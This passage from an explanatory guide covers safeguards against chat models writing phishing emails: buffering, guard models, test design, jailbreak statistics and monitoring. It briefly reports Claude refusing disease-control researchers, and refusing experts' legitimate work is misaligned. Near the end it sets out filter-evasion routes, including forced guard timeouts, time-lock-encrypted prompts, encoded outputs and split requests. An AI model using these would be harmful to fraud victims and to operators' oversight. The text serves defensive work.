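    for batch in chat_model(prompt):      # about 20 tokens at a time
        answer += batch
        reason = reason or suspicion(prompt, answer)
        if not reason and len(answer) - HOLD > sent:
            send(user, answer[sent:len(answer) - HOLD])
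            sent = len(answer) - HOLD
    label, clause = judge(prompt, answer) if reason else ("0", None)
    if label == "0":
        send(user, answer[sent:])         # release the rest
    else:
        send(user, OFFER)                 # offer the scene without the email
    log(user, prompt, answer, reason, label, clause)
```

Once anything flags the answer, the program stops sending text but lets the model finish writing. The guard model then reads the complete exchange once. Four exchanges might go as follows:

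| Exchange | Reason for the second check | Guard model's verdict | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel with the complete email | Classifier score | 1, V1 | The opening of the story, then the offer |
| Bank customer's question, with an answer that quotes the message | Rule check | 0, P1 | The whole answer, after a pause |
| Staff handout that warns against entering passwords | Rule check | 0 | The whole handout, after a pause |
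| Soup recipe | None | Not consulted | The answer as the model writes it |

The rule check wrongly flagged the handout when it ran alone. In the combined system, the same mistake only makes the user wait, because the guard model can overrule it. The classifier may also catch emails that the rule check misses, such as one that tells customers to sign in but doesn't mention a password. An email that both checks miss never reaches the guard model.

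The offer is a fixed sentence, such as "I can't include a ready-to-send message from a bank, but I can write the scene without one." A newly written scene would be more helpful, but it could contain another phishing email, so it would have to go through the same checks.

The log records both the verdict and what raised the suspicion, so staff can later find out whether a wrongful block began with the rule check, the classifier or a failure.

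### Holding back streamed text

In the earlier streaming example, the user had already received the greeting to the bank's customers and the false claim about locked accounts when the classifier blocked the answer. With the same invented scores, this program flags the answer at the greeting because its threshold is lower. The greeting is probably still within the 200 characters the program has held back. If so, the user sees none of the email.

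Holding text back delays every answer slightly. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, the model takes about a second to write 200 characters. A larger buffer would allow for slower detection but make the product feel less responsive. An operator could also hold back each answer until it is complete, which is the safest choice for a severe harm but would irritate users with harmless requests.

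Users wait much longer when their exchanges are flagged. If 2% of exchanges go to a guard model that takes 8.4 seconds, as Qwen3-4B did when it reasoned in writing, the average delay across all exchanges is only 0.17 seconds. But the users in that 2% wait 8.4 seconds, plus the time needed to finish the answer. Many of them will be bank customers and security staff, since their exchanges look most like phishing.

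OpenAI shortens the wait by checking earlier. It says that when the activation classifiers on GPT-6 Astra detect possible harm, the system pauses the text while another check decides whether to resume or block it. With a phishing policy, however, a partial answer may not yet violate anything. A guard model that read only the greeting could correctly return 0, so the program would have to run it again when the password request appeared.

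Some checks run without making anyone wait. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner alongside the answer and intervenes if it finds a violation. This can limit a long conversation, but the user may have copied a short email before it intervenes. The delay matters even more when a model takes actions. OpenAI also monitors Astra for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, but warns that harmful actions can occur before that monitor intervenes.

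### When a check fails

A classifier can crash, a guard model can time out, and either can return output the code can't parse. The operator has to decide in advance whether the system then allows the exchange (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

If the classifier fails, the phishing program treats the exchange as suspicious and sends it to the guard model. If the guard model fails too, the program withholds the rest of the answer. *HydroJEV* (2026) uses the first of these rules in a system that looks for attacks and faults in water networks. If its fast screen fails, the system always passes the case to a slower reviewer.

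Failing closed makes more sense for some harms than for others. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and sends 20,000 of them to the guard model, including 90 phishing attempts. If 0.5% of the guard model calls fail at random, failing closed would withhold about 100 harmless answers a day and stop one extra phishing attempt roughly every two days. Fraudsters can get similar emails elsewhere, so an operator could reasonably allow these exchanges and review the logs. If the 90 attempts sought help with a biological weapon instead, blocking would be justified.

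Attackers can cause failures deliberately, though. If the system fails open, an attacker who discovers that very long conversations make the guard model time out can get every email through. A sensible compromise is to retry once, then block if the guard model is working normally for everyone else. Before the chat model answers, the program should reject any conversation that is too long for the checks.

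The operator needs a plan for when the classifier stops working altogether, because the program will then send all million exchanges to the guard model, 50 times its usual load. The guard model will start to time out, and the service will withhold nearly every answer. The operator could switch off the features most useful to fraudsters, such as bulk email, and rely on the rule check and the logs until the classifier works again. The time limits also need to suit the normal speed of each check. A five-second limit on a guard model that usually takes eight seconds would cause a permanent outage.

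Some failures produce no error. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. One such bug let 128 extra tokens through in Anthropic's earlier tests.

A product may also have a route that the checks don't fully cover. OpenAI doesn't apply its monitor for unauthorised actions to Astra in one of its developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In another, the monitor reads some requests but can't automatically pause the conversation, because those requests carry no lasting identifier linking them. An operator with a website, an app and an API could easily protect two and forget the third. The operator can detect such gaps by regularly sending a known request for a phishing email through every route and alerting staff if a complete email comes back.

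## Testing the policy and repairing it

Sending a known phishing request through every route confirms that the checks are running. It doesn't show whether they would stop a different request for the same email. An operator could pass this test with a filter that matches only the novelist's exact words, and a user who asked for the email as part of a stage play instead of a novel would still get it.

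### Four test sets

To find out whether the policy stops the harm or just one prompt, the operator needs four sets of tests:

1. The original exchange, repeated many times.
2. New framings of the same harm, in which the user still wants a usable phishing email but gives a different pretext, uses another language or spreads the request over several messages.
3. Harmless requests that look similar, such as the bank customer's question.
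4. Ordinary traffic, which the new checks process in shadow mode, without blocking anything.

The first three sets together can show what kind of fault the policy has:

| Original exchange | New framings | Harmless lookalikes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Mostly let through | Allowed | The filter recognises the prompt or the pretext |
| Blocked | Blocked | Mostly blocked | The filter reacts to the topic |
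| Let through | Blocked | Allowed | Something peculiar to the exchange, such as its length, defeats a check |
| Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | The policy works on requests like these |

How many times to repeat the original exchange depends on how often the jailbreak used to work. If it worked half the time, five failures in a row are fairly convincing, because they would happen only 3% of the time if the repair had done nothing. If it worked once in fifty attempts, the operator needs about 150 failures in a row for similar confidence.

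Staff who repair the filter shouldn't see all the new framings. If they train it on every framing in the test, a perfect score may mean only that the filter has learned those framings.

The filter and the whole system also need separate tests. The operator tests the filter on stored pairs of prompts and answers, so that the text is the same every time. To test the whole system, the operator sends only the prompts and counts how many phishing emails reach the user. Counting blocks would be misleading, because the chat model may write the scene without the email, leaving the filter nothing to block.

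### Matched pairs for the phishing policy

Lookalikes are most informative in matched pairs. The two exchanges in a pair share as much wording as possible and differ only in the feature that the policy depends on:

| Violates the policy | Permitted | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| A chapter with a complete email in which a bank tells customers to reply with their passwords | The same chapter with only the email's subject line | Whether the message is ready to send |
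| A fake courier notice from the prompt, with its grammar corrected | The same notice, quoted with its warning signs explained | What the answer does with the notice |
| A training email that asks for a password, headed "For staff training only" | The same email with a note in place of the request | Whether the request is there |
| An IT department's message telling staff to enter their passwords through a link | The same message telling staff to change their passwords in the settings menu | Whether it asks for a password through a link |
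| A supplier's letter giving new bank details for a payment | The same letter asking the customer to pay as usual | Whether it gives new bank details |

A filter passes a pair only if it gets both exchanges right. A filter that flags everything scores 50% on the individual exchanges but 0% on the pairs, and one that guesses at random passes about a quarter of the pairs. If a filter often fails the third pair, it is probably reacting to the heading or to the style of a bank email.

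Shadow mode is meant to show how often such cases arise in real use, which written pairs can't do. Staff can read the exchanges that the new filter would have blocked and count the mistakes. Misses are much harder to find. In the earlier example, the narrow rule missed 20 phishing attempts in a million exchanges, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged exchanges would almost certainly contain none. Staff will find more by reviewing exchanges that scored just below the threshold, or by running a slower guard model on a large sample.

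Users don't appeal or try another wording in shadow mode, because the filter takes no action against them. An operator can observe those reactions by turning the filter on for a small share of users first. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic had begun using a classifier for nuclear-weapons conversations on a limited amount of Claude's traffic. Anthropic had measured its accuracy at 96% in preliminary tests. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms on a chosen set of examples, so an operator can't use it to predict how many harmless conversations a classifier will flag in use.

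### Why a single wording misleads

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested whether models refuse consistently when a harmless request is reworded. They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five rewordings of each. Automatic checks discarded rewordings that strayed from the original meaning or changed too little, which left about 10,000 prompts.

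For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They then scored how differently the model had processed the refused prompt and the answered ones, based on its representation of the words and how predictable it found them. A high score counts as "confusion", meaning that the model refused one request and answered others that meant nearly the same:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Share of refusals with high confusion |
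|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |

Mistral refused 499 prompts and Qwen refused 500, so they look almost the same if you only count refusals. But about 204 of Mistral's refusals had high confusion scores, compared with two of Qwen's. A user whom Mistral refuses may get an answer by changing a few words, so a tester who tries only one wording could easily misjudge the model.

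The percentages do not measure the share of requests whose verdict flips. The score depends on weights and a cut-off that Anonto and colleagues chose after trying many combinations, and the answered prompts most similar to a refused one may not be rewordings of it. The models are also fairly old. An operator can measure flips more directly by wording each request six ways and counting the requests that get mixed verdicts.

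Rewording a harmful request can also change whether the answer is safe. In the OpenSafeIntent tests, a quarter of the dual-use requests got safe answers in some wordings and unsafe answers in others. A request should therefore count as passing the test only if every wording gets a safe answer. A filter that catches each wording 90% of the time would catch all ten wordings of a request only about 35% of the time, if its errors were independent.

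### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the operator tries 300 new framings and no phishing email gets through. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a filter that fails rarely may pass 300 trials by luck. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

The operator can find the largest failure rate that is still plausible by setting this chance to 5% and solving for p:

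p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, p is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three. The limits for other results are:

| Failures | 30 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
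| One | 14.9% | 1.6% | 0.16% |

Test prompts are often less independent than they look. If the operator writes ten framings and has a language model reword each one 30 times, the 30 versions of a framing will tend to pass or fail together. A common correction estimates how many independent trials the test is worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each framing, and ρ measures how closely their results match, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 trials give as much information as about 44 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 6.6%. If ρ is 1, they give as much information as ten, and the limit is 26%.

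The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. An attacker looks for prompts the testers didn't think of, and an untested framing could work every time without contradicting the result.

Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one email in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

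### Tests that adapt to the defence

A fixed list of attacks is useful for comparing two versions of a filter, because both face the same test. But a real attacker can learn from a refusal and change the request, which a fixed list doesn't do. If the list is public, developers may also have trained their models on it. To estimate how well a filter will hold up against a determined person, the operator needs testers, or an automated attacker, that adapt to the filter's responses.

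Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report tests of 15 commercial models by the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single attack prompts and also ran conversations in which the attacker could adapt:

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
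| Range for all 15 models | 2.19–64.91% | 7.89–88.30% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe in the first column, but attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often in conversation. Persistence didn't help against Amazon's three Nova models, which all did better in conversation, one by almost 35 percentage points. The two tests used different sets of attacks, which may explain part of these gaps.

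Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may have, so their figures don't measure what ordinary users could obtain. The conversation results also come from only about 97 conversations per model, and the attacks weren't fully independent because each conversation contained several.

In July, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Cisco researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%, but that appears to be the highest figure in Cisco's May report, which covered attacks of every kind. The finding shows that the safeguards failed, but not how useful the information would have been to someone building a weapon. The same article reports that Claude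 blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so strict safeguards can evidently refuse experts and still fail against a persistent attacker.

Automated attackers can adapt much faster than people. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that has withstood only human testers may therefore be weaker than it seems.

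### Official guidance on testing safeguards

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps for developers of advanced models:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
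3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-teaming results and tests on existing datasets, and have outsiders produce or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The first step, which is easy to neglect, is to write the policy as a requirement that testers can try to disprove, such as "A fraudster with no special skill, working alone for a day, can't get a ready-to-send phishing email." The rule "Users may not create phishing emails" applies to users, so no test result could show whether the safeguards meet it.

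In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposed measuring how much effort an attacker needs to evade safeguards. The hours red-teamers spent finding each weakness in Constitutional Classifiers++ are one such measure. Effort is more useful than a success rate because evaluators can compare it with the effort a real attacker would be willing to make.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) explains how to turn that effort into an estimate of harm. The developer estimates the harm if the model didn't exist, then the harm with an unprotected model, and then the harm with safeguards that slow misuse. The uplift is the last estimate minus the first.

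As an invented example, fraudsters might run 1,000 phishing campaigns a year without the model, 1,200 with an unprotected model and 1,040 with a protected one. The safeguards would prevent 160 campaigns, and the model would still add 40. The weakest step in this calculation is converting hours into campaigns, because nobody knows exactly how long a fraudster will keep trying before giving up or switching to another model.

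Tests of how much effort an attack takes don't measure how safeguards affect legitimate users. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers also publish false positive rates on harmless prompts. Otherwise a developer could get an excellent robustness score by refusing almost everything.

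GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since its safeguards may differ between platforms. The Next Web's September 2026 headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* illustrates the risk.

### Finding failures after release

Some failures appear only when many people use the system. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report them, while other reporting programmes rely on goodwill or reputation. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and it can grade the submissions on its draft severity scale. Researchers are more likely to report what a programme asks for, so one limited to cybersecurity will receive few reports of phishing jailbreaks.

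Investigators can also start from actual misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Anthropic says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards. It chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

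Legitimate users mostly expose the opposite error, in which the system restricts a harmless request. When a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system passed the question to a weaker model. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the same question later got a normal answer. An appeal button next to each block would bring in more such cases. But people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so if staff overturned 150 of 200 appealed blocks, that wouldn't mean three-quarters of all blocks were wrong.

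### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude judge each conversation immediately after it answers. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. For the novelist's chapter, Claude might record fraud, no refusal and a high priority, because the story contains a complete email in a bank's name.

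The method needs little compute because it reuses the network's intermediate results for the conversation, which are still in memory. A Chinese news report on the system, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra compute at less than 2%.

On Fable 5, the self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for any kind of phishing that both miss.

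A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for automatic penalties. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, the self-assessments would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others. Only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Staff need the priority scores and patterns across an account to decide which conversations to read.

A model can recognise that a request is harmful even when it has just agreed to it, because recognising harm and refusing are separate behaviours. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a study of commercial monitoring systems, warns that a language model will often answer a question it flags as harmful. A jailbreak that stops a model from refusing may therefore leave its ability to recognise harm fairly intact.

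The judgement is still vulnerable to jailbreaks. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which messages were blocked and keep changing them. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments after the fact, when attackers don't get that feedback. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation and refers organisations with several high-priority flags to staff.

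Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case described by 凤凰网, a single API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. In another, a group was using Claude Code to automate romance scams. The method also seems to work on harms that aren't in its training data. When Anthropic removed all fraud examples from that data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases.

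Reviewing conversations afterwards requires records that some business customers don't let Anthropic keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic began a public beta test of a system for these customers. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

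### Repairing a failure without widening the rule

The right repair depends on which part of the system failed. In the phishing program, the log usually shows this:

| What the log shows | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No check was suspicious | The classifier hasn't learned this framing | Retrain it with harmful and harmless examples |
| The guard model returned 0 under P1 | The clause is unclear or too generous | Revise the clause and add an example |
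| The guard model returned 1, but the user got the email | There is a bug, or the program held back too little text | Fix the code |
| There is no entry | The route bypasses the checks | Connect the route |

A developer needs examples to retrain a filter, but a new jailbreak may provide only one or two. In 2024 researchers proposed a method called rapid response, in which a language model generates many variations of the known examples and the developer retrains the filter on them. The aim is to block a whole family of attacks within hours of the first report, rather than anticipate every attack before release. By May 2025 Anthropic's assessment of its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse included the effectiveness of rapid response.

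For the stage play, the operator could generate 500 plays that contain usable phishing emails. If it trained the filter on those alone, the filter might learn to flag plays in general. Each play therefore needs a harmless version with the same characters and the same fraud but no usable email.

Even careful repairs can together block many harmless exchanges, though the number each one blocks looks small by itself. If each repair wrongly blocks another 0.02% of harmless exchanges, and no two repairs block the same ones, 20 repairs will block 0.4%, or about 4,000 in a million. Anthropic's repair for the Amazon technique also increased false positives.

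A limit on false positives should therefore apply to the whole system. When a repair would push the system over the limit, the operator has to make the new rule more precise or remove an old one. Emergency fixes are good candidates for removal. The operator can switch one off in a test copy of the system and rerun the attacks it was meant to stop. If the retrained classifier catches them, the fix only adds false positives.

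After any repair, the operator has to rerun all four test sets, because retraining can weaken a filter against attacks it used to catch. The operator also adds the new jailbreak to the first set and replaces any framings used in the repair with new ones.

### Harmful prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Theoretical results suggest that testing and repair can never produce a perfect filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

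Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, chooses a number r, and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. The creator can use the primes to take a shortcut, but anyone who doesn't know them has to start with r and square t times in a row.

For example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and r is 2 and t is 10. Squaring 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 16. The creator can instead divide 2^10, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With a very large n and t, the slow method could take longer than a filter is allowed to run.

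In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it, but the filter doesn't, and it can't distinguish the prompt from any other.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles that nobody can solve quickly exist.
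- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The filter can't inspect the model's internal workings while it is in use.
- The filter has to let almost all innocent prompts through.
- The model looks for hidden requests of this kind and obeys them.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, so the theorem doesn't show that Claude or GPT can be attacked in this way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. That is a good reason not to rely on a prompt filter alone, but it doesn't show how often real filters will fail.

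They also prove that when harm is hard to detect, even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail to recognise harmful answers. They point out that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, building an output filter is trivial. A phishing email has to be readable to its victim, so an output filter is much more likely to catch one than to catch a business plan whose harm becomes clear only years later.

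However, a fraudster could ask the model to encode the email. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a model that can apply any reversible code and a user who can decode the answer. Any harmless-looking text might then be an encoded forbidden text. A filter that sees only the answer, and has to block every encoded version of a forbidden text, must therefore block either everything or nothing.

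This argument doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, because the prompt may explain the code. For those filters, Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter could judge every prompt correctly. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but antivirus software has similar trouble on real computers.

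Their third argument describes an attack that needs no code, in which a user requests harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. V4 of the phishing policy is also open to this attack. The user has to know how the parts fit together, so the attack is most useful to people who already have some expertise.

These results don't rule out other kinds of protection. The first theorem assumes that a filter can't read the model's internal activations, but a probe does. Self-assessment uses the model's full ability to judge a conversation. Neither method comes with a guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues recommend methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and restricting what untrusted text can make a system do. The earlier rule that lets a firm send training emails only to its own domain is one such restriction.

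The strictest option is to let the model choose only from answers the operator approved in advance. A bank's chatbot with 200 fixed replies could not write a phishing email directly. In theory, a user could still get one by having the model use two replies as a code for 0 and 1. At eight digits per character, an email of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 replies, while a fraudster could write the email by hand in a few minutes.
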